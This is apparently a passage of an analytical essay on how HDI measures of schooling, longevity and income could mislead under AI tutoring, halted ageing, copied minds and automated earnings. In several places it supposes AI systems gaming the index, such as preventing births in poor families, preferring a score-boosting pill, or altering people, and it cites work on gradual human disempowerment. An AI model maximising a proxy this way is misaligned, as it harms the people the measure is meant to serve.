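The HDI would take decades to fall by the full amount. Expected years of schooling would drop as soon as children began leaving school earlier, which would lower the HDI to 0.669. Mean years of schooling would fall only as those children turned 25, and might not fall at all where surveys record only the highest level completed.

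Learning-adjusted years would not solve the problem. If the average test score stayed at 450, halving expected years would halve the learning-adjusted figure from 8.6 to 4.3, because the formula multiplies years by score. The score would have to reach 900 to compensate, but the HCI+ scale stops at 625. The Bank's weights would then imply expected earnings about 40% lower than before for the country's children, even though they would know just as much. The formula depends on a given score reflecting a given amount of learning per year, and AI tutors would have changed that relationship.

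### Full attendance with less learning

Pupils can also keep going to school but learn less because they hand their thinking to machines. Something like this may already have happened in one county in central China. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) uses records for 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12 over 30 months to compare those who took up AI at different times with those who never did. Six months after pupils started using AI, their homework scores were 18% higher and the time they spent on each assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to 45, but their scores in monthly closed-book exams were 20% lower. Scores eventually fell by 24% in the high school entrance exam and by 18% in the university entrance exam.

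About four-fifths of the AI users finished their homework much faster than even the fastest pupils without AI, and this group accounted for most of the learning losses. Exam results were about the same for non-users and for AI users who spent as long on their homework. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) also finds that generative AI reduced study time and knowledge among users of a commercial mathematics platform.

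The Chinese pupils chose whether to use AI, so the study cannot establish cause as firmly as a randomised trial. In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes points out that a child whose parents move away for work might both turn to AI and do worse at school. He thinks this could explain only a small part of the result. But he calls the drop in monthly exam scores, 1.4 standard deviations, extraordinarily large for education research. Strömberg and colleagues explain that averaging across subjects narrows the spread of scores, and that the loss is about half as large by the more usual measure. Even the smaller figure is several times the gain in most of the favourable trials, which is a reason to wait for a second study before relying on the exact size.

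None of these losses would affect the HDI as long as the pupils stayed enrolled. If the invented country kept its 12 expected years but its average test score fell from 450 to 360, the measures would compare as follows:

| | Before | Same learning, half the time | Same time, less learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected years of schooling | 12 | 6 | 12 |
| Mean years of schooling | 9 | 4.5 | 9 |
| Average test score | 450 | 450 | 360 |
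| HDI | 0.7402 | 0.5875 | 0.7402 |
| Learning-adjusted years | 8.6 | 4.3 | 6.9 |

The HDI falls when people have lost no knowledge and stays the same when they have. Learning-adjusted years do fall when people lose knowledge, but they fall further when nobody has lost any. Even the figure of 6.9 depends on testing pupils without AI. If pupils could use AI in the exam, the average score might not fall at all.

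### Five readings of a school year

There are at least five candidate readings of what a year of schooling stands for: time at school, tested knowledge, unaided ability, ability with tools, and capability. Tested knowledge is what pupils score in the exams they take, while unaided ability is what they can work out for themselves, including on unfamiliar problems. When pupils learned mainly at school and had few tools, the five mostly rose together. Here are three pupils for whom they differ:

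| Reading | Learns as much at home in half the time | Attends school but lets AI do her homework | Is blind and reads with speech software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time at school | Half | Full | Full |
| Tested knowledge | Full | Reduced | Depends on whether the exam allows the software |
| Unaided ability | Full | Reduced | Low for printed text |
| Ability with tools | Full | Full, or higher | Full |
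| Capability | Full for learning, perhaps less for company | Depends on whether she can keep and check the AI | Full, if she can keep the software |

Tested knowledge and unaided ability are easy to confuse because exams measure both to some degree. An hour of GRE tutoring raised scores by several points, but it probably did not make anyone much better at reasoning in general. In the Chinese data, scores on monthly exams, which test recent learning, reached their full decline within six months, while scores on entrance exams, which test accumulated skill, took about two years. A researcher who tested pupils after one year could therefore reach quite different conclusions from the two kinds of exam.

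The choice between unaided ability and ability with tools is harder, because using tools well is a real skill. Few people think a pupil has missed out on an education because she uses a calculator. The choice depends partly on whether she will ever have to manage without the tool. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* describes a study of colonoscopy in which doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. The study cannot rule out other causes. If AI did cause the decline, it would matter to a patient who comes in when the system is down, though it might not to one whose clinic always has a working system.

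Understanding can matter even while the tool is working. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people replied to a work email about a problem, some with an AI assistant. Afterwards, they all had to imagine that their boss had not read the reply and was asking what had caused the problem, and they had to answer without AI. Two people could send equally good emails but differ completely in how well they answered this question, so a measure of ability with tools would miss the difference.

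Capability, the reading closest to UNDP's stated purpose, includes only some of the abilities that depend on tools. Sen's example is a bicycle, which is useful only to someone who can ride it. Similarly, an AI system extends a pupil's capability only if she can count on having it and can tell when it is wrong. The blind pupil's software meets this test as long as she can keep it, so a measure of unaided ability would badly underrate her. Capability also covers things schools provide that no exam measures. The girl who learns at home may need friends and a certificate that employers accept, and her parents may have to give up work to look after her.

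Capability in public life is the hardest to measure. A voter who asks an AI system whether a proposed tax is fair may get a better answer than she could have worked out alone. But if the government that wants the tax also controls the AI system, she needs enough knowledge and confidence to question the answer, or other people to argue about it with. Her years at school might have given her all of these, but an exam taken without AI might miss them, and so might a test of how well she uses AI.

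## What do life expectancy and a head count measure if ageing is stopped or minds can be copied?

Ten extra years of life are worth having whichever technology provides them, so a count of years lived looks more robust than a count of years at school. Life expectancy, the HDI's only measure of health, summarises one year's death rates instead of counting the years people have lived. It is a fair guide to the length of people's lives while those rates change slowly, but it can be wrong by years when they change fast.

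World life expectancy fell by 1.8 years between 2019 and 2021, during the pandemic, according to UN News' *‘The world is failing its health checkup,’ says WHO* (2025). A baby born in 2021 is unlikely to face that year's death rates again at 40 and at 70, so the fall does not mean that she lost 1.8 years of her future. When death rates are steadily falling, the figure is also too low as a forecast. The official figure for the United States in 2002 was 77.3 years, but Rodríguez, in *Demographic translation and tempo effects*, notes that a child born there that year would probably live longer. In a simulation of patients with a rare disease, reported in *Understanding bias when estimating life expectancy from age at death*, the one-year method also substantially underestimated survival whenever treatment was improving.

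### The dispute over tempo effects

Demographers know that life expectancy is a poor forecast, but they disagree about whether it correctly describes the present. In 2002 John Bongaarts and Griffith Feeney argued that when death rates are falling, life expectancy overstates how long people would live under present conditions, and understates it when they are rising. They attributed this to a tempo effect, a change in the number of events in a year caused by a change in their timing.

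The idea comes from the study of births, as Barbi explains in *How long do we live?*, which introduces a collection of papers on the dispute. If women start having children later, fewer babies are born each year during the change, even if every woman ends up with as many as before. To correct for this, Bongaarts and Feeney had proposed dividing the fertility rate by 1 − r, where r is the yearly rise in the average age of mothers. If the rate is 1.8 children per woman and the average age rises by 0.1 years annually, the corrected rate is 2.0.

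To see how this might apply to deaths, suppose everyone takes a pill on New Year's Day that postpones each person's death by exactly three months. Nobody dies until April, so the year has a quarter fewer deaths. If the risk of death rises by about 10% with each year of age, a life expectancy of 79.4 years jumps by about three years. A year later it falls back to about 79.65, because the pill added only three months to each person's life.

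*Life Expectancy at Current Rates vs. Current Conditions* (Vaupel, 2002) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. It distinguishes life expectancy at current rates, the conventional figure, from life expectancy under current conditions, which is the average lifespan of people who spend their whole lives under the present health regime. In Vaupel's example, a treatment saves half of those who would otherwise die, but leaves them so frail that they survive for only two more years on average. The conventional figure rises from 79.4 to 86.3 years because deaths have halved and few of those saved have had time to die. It then falls to 80.4 as they die. Life expectancy under current conditions is 80.4 from the start, because half the population gains two years.

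Critics object to calling this a distortion. Rodríguez points out that women can change both how many children they have and when, but everyone dies once, so only the timing of deaths can change. He says the conventional figure gives the length of life at today's death rates, while Bongaarts and Feeney's adjusted figure reflects past mortality. Kenneth Wachter, whose paper Barbi summarises, showed that under Bongaarts and Feeney's assumptions the adjusted figure is a weighted average of recent life expectancies. He considers the conventional figure's sensitivity to sudden change an advantage. In *Tempo effects in mortality*, Guillot found no clear evidence that actual populations experience the delays Bongaarts and Feeney assume.

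On the other side, Marc Luy found that adjusted figures fitted the expected trends in eastern and western Germany better. Bongaarts, in *Five period measures of longevity*, reported that three alternatives to the conventional figure nearly agreed with one another for women in Denmark, England and Wales, and Sweden. That is good evidence that the three measure the same thing, but they could all be measuring mortality in the recent past. The right correction also depends on how a treatment works. The pill delays every death equally, as Bongaarts and Feeney assume. Hervé Le Bras instead modelled the removal of one cause of death and found that the conventional figure needed no correction.

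The difference between life expectancy "at current rates" and "under current conditions" is usually modest. For Swedish women in 1975, Vaupel put it at between eight months and just under two years, depending on how much people differ in frailty. A year of life expectancy adds only 0.015 to the HDI's health index. But a medical breakthrough could make the two readings differ greatly. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025* (2025) uses the first in its definition, so an AI system told to raise the figure in time for the next report would choose the three-month pill over a childhood vaccine that added five years to every life but prevented no deaths until the children grew old.

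### Years in good health

UNDP calls its health dimension "a long and healthy life", and healthy life expectancy (HALE) is closer to that phrase than life expectancy is. HALE, which the World Health Organization (WHO) publishes, is the average number of years a person can expect to live in full health. Statisticians give each year spent with an illness or disability a weight below 1. Someone who lives for 70 years in full health and ten more with an illness weighted at 0.6 has 76 healthy years.

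Worldwide, healthy life expectancy (HALE) is roughly ten years shorter than life expectancy. WHO's *World health statistics 2026* (2026) reports that both were still slightly below their 2019 levels, after the pandemic had reversed nearly a decade of progress. Women's life expectancy had fully recovered by 2023, as had overall life expectancy in many lower-income regions, while the Americas were the hardest hit.

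Healthy life expectancy (HALE) is a purposive reading that statisticians already calculate, so it is a useful test of how far such a reading can go. It still depends on one year's rates, and its weights are a second difficulty. A blind person's year counts for less than a sighted person's, even if speech software and well-designed streets let her do nearly everything she wants. If capability is what matters, the weight should depend on the software and the streets as well as on her eyesight. Adding up weighted years also lets enough bad years outweigh good ones. A thousand years at a weight of 0.1 come to 100 healthy years, more than a life of 85 years in perfect health. Nobody has had to decide whether that ranking is right, because people have lived for only about 80 years.

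### A country without ageing

The drug rapamycin makes laboratory mice live longer, but no trial has shown that any treatment stops ageing in people. Life expectancy has risen from often under 30 years to the 80s in some rich countries. Economics from the Top Down's *The Human Lifespan Probably has an Upper Limit … and Why That’s Good* (2026) disputes the common inference that lifespans can therefore keep growing. Much of the rise came from fewer childhood deaths, which raise the average lifespan but not the maximum. Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at 122, still has the longest documented life. The cases below test the HDI's formula and are not forecasts.

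Suppose a treatment stops ageing and everyone's risk of death stays at 0.1% a year, roughly what people in their thirties face in many rich countries. Life expectancy would then be 1/0.001, or about 1,000 years. About 8% of people would still die before 85, and more than a third would live past 1,000. The figure would also be very unstable, since one extra death per 1,000 people a year would halve it to 500 years.

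The HDI would reflect almost none of this gain, because it caps life expectancy at 85 years. Hong Kong's published scores show the effect. Its life expectancy in 2023 was 85.5 years, and its discount for unequal ages at death was 2.3%. UNDP's *HDR25 Statistical Annex Tables 1–7* (2025) gives it an adjusted health index of 0.977, which is 1 less the 2.3% discount. Without the cap, the index would have been about 0.985. But the cap has a purpose. If UNDP removed it, the ageless country's health index would be 15.1, and such a country, if rich, could have an HDI above 1 even with an education index of 0.1.

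The inequality-adjusted index would behave worse, because it could fall. Imagine that everyone in a country lives to exactly 75, and that half the population then gains lives of 1,000 years while the other half still dies at 75. The mean age at death is 537.5 and the geometric mean is √(75 × 1,000), or about 274. The Atkinson measure is therefore 1 − 274/537.5, or 0.49. Here are the results, with the ageless country for comparison:

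| | Life expectancy | Health index | A | Adjusted health index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies at 75 | 75 | 0.846 | 0 | 0.846 |
| Half die at 75, half at 1,000 | 537.5 | 1.000 | 0.490 | 0.510 |
| Everyone has a 0.1% risk each year | 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.439 | 0.561 |

If schooling and income stay the same, treating half the population raises the country's HDI by 6% but lowers its IHDI by 16%, even though no one's life is shorter. The ageless country does almost as badly on the IHDI, although everyone has the same treatment and the same risk of death. When that risk is constant, chance spreads deaths over many centuries, and the formula lowers the score for that spread as it would for a gap between rich and poor.

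The adjusted index falls because UNDP caps the average at 85 before applying the discount. The cap removes most of the gain in average lifespan, but the discount still reflects the full gap between the two halves. On its own, Atkinson's measure treats the half-and-half country as equivalent to one where everyone lives for 274 years, a large improvement on 75. If UNDP applied the discount first and the cap afterwards, the adjusted index would be 1. The order hardly matters in ordinary conditions. If the luckier half lived to 95, the published method would give 0.993, and the adjusted index would not drop below its starting value until they lived past about 246.

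Even the direction of the change depends on how statisticians treat the last row, "100+", of the life tables from which UNDP takes ages at death. If they treated everyone in that row as dying at 100, A would be only 0.01 and the adjusted index would rise to 0.99.

Anyone who reads the index purposively has to ask whether the half-and-half country is really worse off. Under the published formula, taking the treatment away from those who have it would raise the adjusted index from 0.51 back to 0.846. The philosopher Derek Parfit raised a similar difficulty, known as the levelling-down objection, for the view that equality is good in itself. That view implies that making the better-off worse off is in one way an improvement, even if it helps nobody. One reply is that the short-lived half may lose in ways that ages at death do not record, for example if people with 1,000 years ahead of them hold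 the best land and the highest offices for centuries. That would be a serious loss of capability, but detecting it would require looking at what the short-lived can still do, because the spread of ages would be the same if the long-lived shared everything.

### Who is in the count

All these averages are per person, so a country can also change them by changing who counts as a person. Suppose nine people earn $20,000 a year and a tenth earns $500. Their mean income is $18,050, and the Atkinson measure of inequality is 0.234. If the tenth person is no longer counted, the mean rises to $20,000 and measured inequality falls to zero, just as they would if the government raised her income to $20,000.

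UNDP calculates income per person by dividing national income by the midyear population. It takes the population figure from others' statistics, so the decision about who belongs in it is made before UNDP calculates anything. A woman might drop out of that figure because she died, because officials deported her, or because a household survey missed her when she was sleeping in a station. The formula does not distinguish between these cases.

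Copied minds would allow the reverse manoeuvre, which is to add people. An emulation is a computer simulation of a particular brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody has emulated a human brain. If someone did, making a second copy might cost no more than copying a file and renting a computer to run it. Suppose that the country of ten gains 90 emulated workers and its statisticians count them. Using the same incomes for the average and for the inequality measure, the results would be:

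| Who counts | Mean income | A | Income index | Adjusted income index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten people | $18,050 | 0.234 | 0.785 | 0.601 |
| The nine richest | $20,000 | 0 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| Ten people and 90 copies earning $20,000 each | $19,805 | 0.027 | 0.799 | 0.778 |
| Ten people and 90 copies earning $500 each | $2,255 | 0.691 | 0.471 | 0.145 |

If the copies are well paid, the tenth person's poverty almost disappears from the statistics even though she is still counted, so a rule against dropping anyone from the count would not prevent this. Badly paid copies would make the country look destitute, although the original ten have lost nothing. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *The Age of Em* (2016) that low pay is more likely, because copies would compete for work until wages fell close to the cost of running them.

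Life expectancy is harder still to extend to copies. Suppose that 100 babies are born each year and all of them live to 80. A company also makes 100 copies a year of a 40-year-old accountant, runs each for a week and deletes it. The statisticians have at least three ways to record this:

| How they treat a copy | Life expectancy | Health index |
|---|---|---|
| As part of the accountant's own life, or as software | 80 | 0.923 |
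| As a person born at the moment of copying | 40 | 0.308 |
| As a person who is already 40 | 55 | 0.542 |

In the second case, half of all births end in death within a week. In the third, the copies account for 100 deaths but live only about two years in total, which raises the death rate at age 40 so much that only 37% of the people in the life table survive that year of age. The medical facts about the babies are the same in every row.

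Suspended people would cause the opposite problem. Cryonics companies already store several hundred bodies and brains in the hope of reviving them, and the law treats these people as dead. If revival became a real prospect, a government might record them as alive. A country that put everyone into storage at the point of death would have no deaths, and its health index would rise to the maximum. The people in storage would also count in the midyear population but earn nothing. Once there were as many of them as active residents, income per person would have halved, lowering the income index by 0.105.

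If minds could be copied, the categories behind "at birth" and "per person" would break down, not just the indicators' correlation with welfare. These categories have worked because each person has had one birth and one death, and a census taker could count bodies. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit used imaginary cases of duplication to question whether there must always be a fact about which later person is the original. If two people wake up with all of someone's memories and character, each has everything that would normally make them the same person as her, but they cannot both be her because they are two different people. Parfit concluded that identity is not what matters in survival. A statistician who accepted this would still have to decide how many people to count.

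### What a definition can settle

UNDP's definition of life expectancy refers to a "newborn infant", so on a literal reading the accountant's copies do not count towards it or the health index based on it. Deleting a copy could still be harmful, depending on whether it has experiences and interests of its own. If it does, deleting it after a week might resemble killing someone, or it might resemble the original forgetting a week. People who agree on all the facts about the software could still disagree about this.

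By contrast, the formula permits a government to leave out the tenth person, as long as the official population figure does too, but hardly any moral view would treat her poverty as less important because a census missed her. An AI system extending the index could handle her case correctly without a theory of personal identity, just by checking whether a higher score came from someone's life getting better.

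That test fails when the number of people depends on the policy. The HDI is an average, so adding people with below-average incomes lowers it, even if their lives are good and nobody else loses. UNDP uses the average to compare the people who exist, not to recommend how many there should be, but an AI system that maximised the index could raise it by preventing births in poor families. Adding up everyone's welfare instead would avoid this, but it leads to what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that a vast population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one whose members all flourish. Philosophers have since proved that no theory can satisfy every condition that most people find plausible, so a statistics office cannot settle the problem by choosing a different definition.

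One response is to fix who judges the outcomes. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, considers AI systems that learn their goals from human values and might then alter people to make them easier to satisfy. He proposes a utility function in which humans at one time evaluate outcomes at another. If the judges are the ten people alive when the system starts work, it gains nothing by removing the poorest person, because the outcome still has to be good by her values. It also cannot outvote her by making copies of people. But a permanently fixed list of judges would give no say to anyone born later, and Hibbard also discusses systems that adapt to the values of an evolving humanity.

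Such a system needs a rule for admitting new members. Hibbard wants AI developers to represent the interests of all future humans, but people disagree about whether an emulation is a future human. Admitting emulations on equal terms is also risky, as Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom explain in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021). If every copy had a vote, whoever could afford the most copies could win an election.

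## What does income per person measure when machines do most of the earning?

The people who could afford the most copies would also collect the most income from them, and the owners of ordinary AI systems would likewise collect what their systems earned. That income would raise GNI per person even if most people received none of it.

The HDI uses GNI per person as evidence that people can afford a decent life. UNDP's notes on the Gender Development Index describe this dimension as "command over economic resources". The proxy works only if national income reaches households and they can buy what they need with it.

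Both conditions have held fairly well because people did most of the work and most of the buying. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how humanity could lose influence without a sudden AI takeover, puts labour's share of US GDP at around 60% for over a century and consumer spending at around 70%. Companies paid workers and sold them things, so a rise in national income usually brought higher wages and more household spending.

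To estimate separate incomes for women and men in its Gender Development Index, UNDP divides all of GNI in proportion to the wages each sex earns. Women in Ecuador earned 44.2% of wages in 2023, so UNDP credited them with 44.2% of national income, or $12,333 per woman against $15,649 per man. If wages were only a tenth of national income, this method would still divide the other nine-tenths according to each sex's share of wages.

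### Income that bypasses households

The share of US income that goes to workers has been falling for decades. It fell from 66.2% of nonfarm business income in late 1960 to 53.7% in early 2026, according to Phillips (2026) in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*. It then fell to 52.8%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. A different measure, pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, was 49.6% in the third quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). By that measure, 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

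Kulveit and colleagues' steady 60% comes from a different data set, and such series differ in, for example, how they treat the self-employed. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, accepts that measurement explains some of the decline but sees a clear downward trend after adjusting for it, according to Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Urges Preparation For Possible ‘Serious Short-Term Disruptions’ In Labor Market*.

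AI explains little of the decline in labour's share so far. Barr says that the decline began in 2001 and that AI has displaced relatively few workers. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, reports that the economist Gregory Daco thinks recent productivity gains also predate AI. According to a 2025 estimate for European regions, cited in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026), AI may have lowered labour's share by 0.09 to 0.31 percentage points. Long (2026), in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor’s Share of Income*, considers the worry overstated and advises governments not to redesign their taxes around it.

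Workers' falling share of GDP has not yet caused a collapse in household spending, which is still around 70% of US GDP. McGeever, in *Can productivity boom lift US workers' record low share of GDP?*, explains that rising asset prices have supported spending and that people are drawing down their savings. Income can therefore reach households without passing through wages, but very unevenly. Barr notes that the richest 1% of US households hold about a third of the country's wealth and the poorer half holds 2%. McGeever also cites figures showing that productivity rose by more than 90% between 1980 and 2025 while hourly pay rose by 33%. On the HDI's logarithmic scale, a 90% rise in income adds 0.097 to the income index and a 33% rise adds 0.043.

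Forecasts of what advanced AI will do to GDP range from marginal effects to explosive growth. O'Neill and colleagues say much of the disagreement arises because AI researchers expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do almost any intellectual task a person can, while most economists do not. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) shows why this matters for people's share of income. If production still needs human thinking, that thinking is the scarce input, and AI's share of income rises at first but later falls. If AI can replace human thinking, physical capital becomes the bottleneck and growth speeds up. In the paper's bleakest case, AI systems own themselves and a growing part of the capital, so they receive the gains.

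A smaller labour share does not always mean lower wages. If national income triples while labour's share falls from 60% to 20%, total wages stay the same. But if national income only doubles for the same fall in share, total wages fall by a third, while the HDI's income index rises by 0.105. Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario in which wages grow for a while and then collapse before automation is complete, so a few years of rising wages would be weak evidence that wages will keep rising with national income.

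Governments could tax the machines' income and pass it on to people. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) expect taxation to change in two stages. In the first, AI displaces workers, and governments may come to rely mainly on taxing consumption. In the second, autonomous systems produce most of the value and absorb a growing share of resources, so human consumption may become too small a tax base. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing these systems to harvesting, because taking more today leaves less to grow. The best rate therefore depends on how much people value the present over the future.

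GNI would keep rising in that second stage even if households got nothing, because national accounts count a new data centre as investment, which is part of national income. An economy could build data centres mainly to design more data centres, and its GNI would grow with each one. GNI is also "gross", meaning statisticians do not subtract the cost of wear. A country that spends a third of its income replacing worn-out chips can therefore have the same GNI as one that spends that third on food.

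### A country with $150,000 per person

Suppose a country's automated companies raise its GNI to $150,000 per person. They spend their profits on more machines, and every household lives on $5,000 per person.

UNDP takes the level of income from the national accounts, and $150,000 is above the ceiling, so the income index is 1. The discount for inequality comes from household incomes, which are all the same, so it is zero and the adjusted index is also 1. Using household income for the level as well would give

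(ln 5,000 − ln 100) / (ln 75,000 − ln 100) = 3.912 / 6.620 = 0.591

If the country has a life expectancy of 75 years, 12 expected years of schooling and 9 mean years of schooling, its official HDI is 0.812, which UNDP classes as "very high". If the formula used household income, the HDI would be 0.682, or "medium".

The official figure also depends on what the owners do with their profits. Suppose the companies pay everything out to one household in every hundred, and the other 99 stay on $5,000 per person. The table compares UNDP's adjusted index with one that simply applies the income formula to the geometric mean of household incomes:

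| | Mean household income per person | A | UNDP's adjusted income index | Index from geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies keep the profits | $5,000 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.591 |
| One household in 100 receives them | $150,000 | 0.964 | 0.036 | 0.603 |
| The same, but the survey misses that household | $5,000 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.591 |
| Every household gets an equal share | $150,000 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

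UNDP's index is the same whether everyone is poor or everyone is rich. It drops almost to zero in the second row because UNDP multiplies an index of logged income by a discount calculated in plain dollars. UNDP does this so that inequality has its full effect. An AI system could raise the score from 0.036 to 1 just by persuading the owners to leave their money in the company. As with very long lives, the problem is that the average and the discount do not match. The third row is also plausible, because household surveys often miss the very rich.

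The figure of 0.591 may not be right. If the state taxes the companies and gives everyone $20,000 worth of free schooling and health care, people effectively live on $25,000, which would score 0.834. The reinvested profits might also pay for consumption later if households own the companies through pension funds or a national fund. If the companies' assets never become available to anyone, they add nothing to what people can do. A purposive reading therefore depends on who can draw on the money, which neither GNI nor a household survey fully records.

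Countries with a lot of oil and gas are the closest current examples of an economy where machines earn the income, because wells need few workers. In UNDP's table for 2023, Brunei has a GNI of $75,827 per person and an HDI of 0.837, and it ranks 51 places lower on the HDI than on income. Georgia has a slightly higher HDI, 0.844, with a GNI of $20,753 per person. The HDI's other indicators help identify some of the cases where income does little for people's lives. Norway also has oil, but it ranks near the top on both measures. It was already a democracy with universal schooling when it found the oil, so its citizens had a say in how the money was spent.

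Ireland's statistics office first reported that GDP had grown by 26% in 2015, largely because multinational companies had moved patents and other assets to the country. The office then developed "modified GNI", which leaves out some of these effects. Correcting the official indicator to suit its purpose required accountants who knew which flows had little to do with life in Ireland.

### Goods that get better or become free

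Price statistics can also cause the opposite error, making people look poorer than they are. To compare incomes over time, statisticians have to remove the effect of changing prices, which is difficult when the goods themselves change.

The economist William Nordhaus studied the problem using artificial light in *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (1996). Conventional indices tracked the prices of the things people bought to get light, such as candles, kerosene and electricity. When a better source replaced a worse one, the indices left out most of the improvement. Nordhaus instead calculated the price of the light itself. In 1800 a worker had to work more than five hours to buy 1,000 lumen-hours of candlelight, slightly less than an old 75-watt bulb gives in one hour. By 1992 the same amount of light took less than half a second of work. The conventional indices had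 overstated the rise in the price of light by a factor of at least 900, or about 3.5% a year for nearly two centuries.

Nordhaus then made a speculative estimate for the whole economy. By the usual figures, real wages had risen 13-fold since 1800, but he thought the true increase might be 40- to 190-fold. On the HDI's scale, the difference between 13-fold and 40-fold is 0.17.

His method is a purposive reading of a price because it tracks the price of light, which is what people bought candles for. It works well because everybody agrees on that purpose and a meter can measure the light. Tutoring by an AI has no agreed unit like the lumen. A statistician could calculate the price of an hour's teaching, of a mark gained in an exam or of a skill the pupil keeps, and the three prices might move in different directions.

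Free services are even harder to measure, since they have no price to correct. The High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP's *Counting What Counts* (2026), a report to the UN Secretary-General, warns that much of their value will stay outside GDP even after countries adopt new accounting standards, which they aim to do by 2030. In *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being* (2019), Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers tried to measure this value by asking Americans how much money they would need to give up a service. Some participants had to give it up to collect the money. The median answer for a month without Facebook was about $48 in 2016 and $38 in 2017. For a year without search engines, it was $17,530. In a companion paper, Brynjolfsson and other co-authors calculated that counting Facebook's benefits would have added between 0.05 and 0.11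 percentage points a year to US growth.

These figures are not incomes. People can name a sum they could never afford to pay, and the values for different services don't add up, because someone who lost search engines would depend more on the other services. Some of the value is also defensive. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that many students who wanted payment to quit TikTok or Instagram while others stayed would have preferred everyone, themselves included, to be off it.

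A later survey by Brynjolfsson, Collis and others in 13 countries valued ten digital goods at about 6% of the countries' combined GDP, and found that poorer people gained more relative to their income. Adding 6% to a country's income would raise its income index by only 0.009. AI could make the omission much bigger. If families who spend a tenth of their income on tutors, lawyers and translators start getting the same help free, and the people who sold it find no other work, measured income falls by a tenth and the index by 0.016, even though the families still get the same help.

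In the $150,000 country, free medical advice and teaching would make life on $5,000 better than it sounds, but people would still have to pay for food and rent from that income.

### Land, status and a say in government

Additional machines can increase the supply of most things, but not of land near a city. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative disempowerment, in which people remain wealthy but lose economic influence, and absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy. Absolute disempowerment could happen if AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials.

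GNI could hide this, because it uses prices for the whole economy. Suppose that housing, food and energy triple in price while everything else halves. If these necessities make up 10% of all spending, the average price level falls by a quarter:

0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.75

A family that spends 60% of its money on necessities would find that its own cost of living had doubled:

0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 2.0

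If incomes in dollars stayed the same, the country would appear a third richer, but the family could afford only half of what it used to buy. Switching to cheaper goods would help somewhat, but housing has no cheap substitute.

What people can do with a given income also depends on what others have. Sen often cited Adam Smith's remark that a labourer in eighteenth-century Europe would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt, although the Greeks and Romans had lived comfortably without linen. Taking part in society is the same capability in both cases, but it costs more in a richer society. If employers, banks and clinics in the $150,000 country deal only with personal AI agents, a family there with $5,000 that cannot afford an agent is worse off than a family with the same income in a country where nobody has one.

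Income has also come with political influence. The High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP writes that concentrated wealth has limited the voice of ordinary people and paid for control of the media. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a deeper change, in which states need their citizens less. States have needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gave even harsh governments a reason to educate them and win their cooperation. A government that relied on taxes from AI companies would have much less reason to do so.

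A family that earns $50,000 per person in wages and one that receives the same amount as a government grant both score 0.939 on the income index. The first family can strike or change employers, whereas the second could lose the whole grant through one government decision. Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund, and in 2016 the governor cut it to $1,022, about half of what the usual formula would have given. The cut infuriated many Alaskans, who could still respond by voting.

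But wages are not safe either, and pensioners in many democracies have defended their benefits for decades without working. Whether votes alone would be enough depends on whether a government would still respect elections once it no longer needed its people. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has seen a society without this mutual dependence. That makes the danger easy to overlook, but it also means their account of what would follow rests more on theory than on evidence.

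### Whether to replace GNI

The obvious replacement for GDP per capita is the income households receive. The International Panel on Social Progress (IPSP 2026) argues that household income and consumption correspond closely to economic welfare in the home, yet economists and the media focus far more on GDP per capita. The UN expert group includes household disposable income per capita among its 31 proposed indicators.

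The main obstacle to using household disposable income is a lack of data. Only about 70 to 80 countries have reported it to the UN, fewer than half of those in the HDI. The usual figure also omits free public services, so a country that taxed people to build a national health service would look poorer. The expert group wants statisticians to correct this.

Countries compile GNI under shared international rules. Statisticians can also check it, because adding up incomes, spending or production should give the same total. A government that wanted to inflate it would have to keep several sets of figures consistent. Switching to household income would also break the comparison with earlier decades. As long as the ratio of household income to GNI stays roughly steady, switching would gain little, because GNI would rank countries in much the same order. For a country like the invented one, GNI's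 reliability would not help, because it would accurately measure something that no longer mattered to most people.

The expert group also considered single numbers to report alongside GDP. One would adjust household disposable income for inequality, raising it in countries more equal than a fixed reference level and lowering it in the others. The invented country would look poor on this measure, though its equality would raise its figure slightly. Another would start from the same figure and reduce it where health, the environment or other conditions fell short. Choosing how much each shortfall should count is difficult. The group calls the HDI's equal weights transparent but "essentially arbitrary". It would prefer weights that reflect what people themselves value, but researchers have not yet worked these out for most dimensions.

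The group's members could not agree on any headline number. Governments are now divided over the same question, according to the United Nations (2026). Its member states resumed talks in November 2026 to negotiate a General Assembly resolution. Some want no headline figure, some want a few, and others want one composite index. Mexico has already matched 21 of the 31 indicators to its own data. A dashboard would show that the households in the $150,000 country have only $5,000 each, but readers could easily overlook that figure in one row out of 31, whereas Haq wanted a single number that would attract attention.

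## How could an indicator be tied to its purpose instead of its formula?

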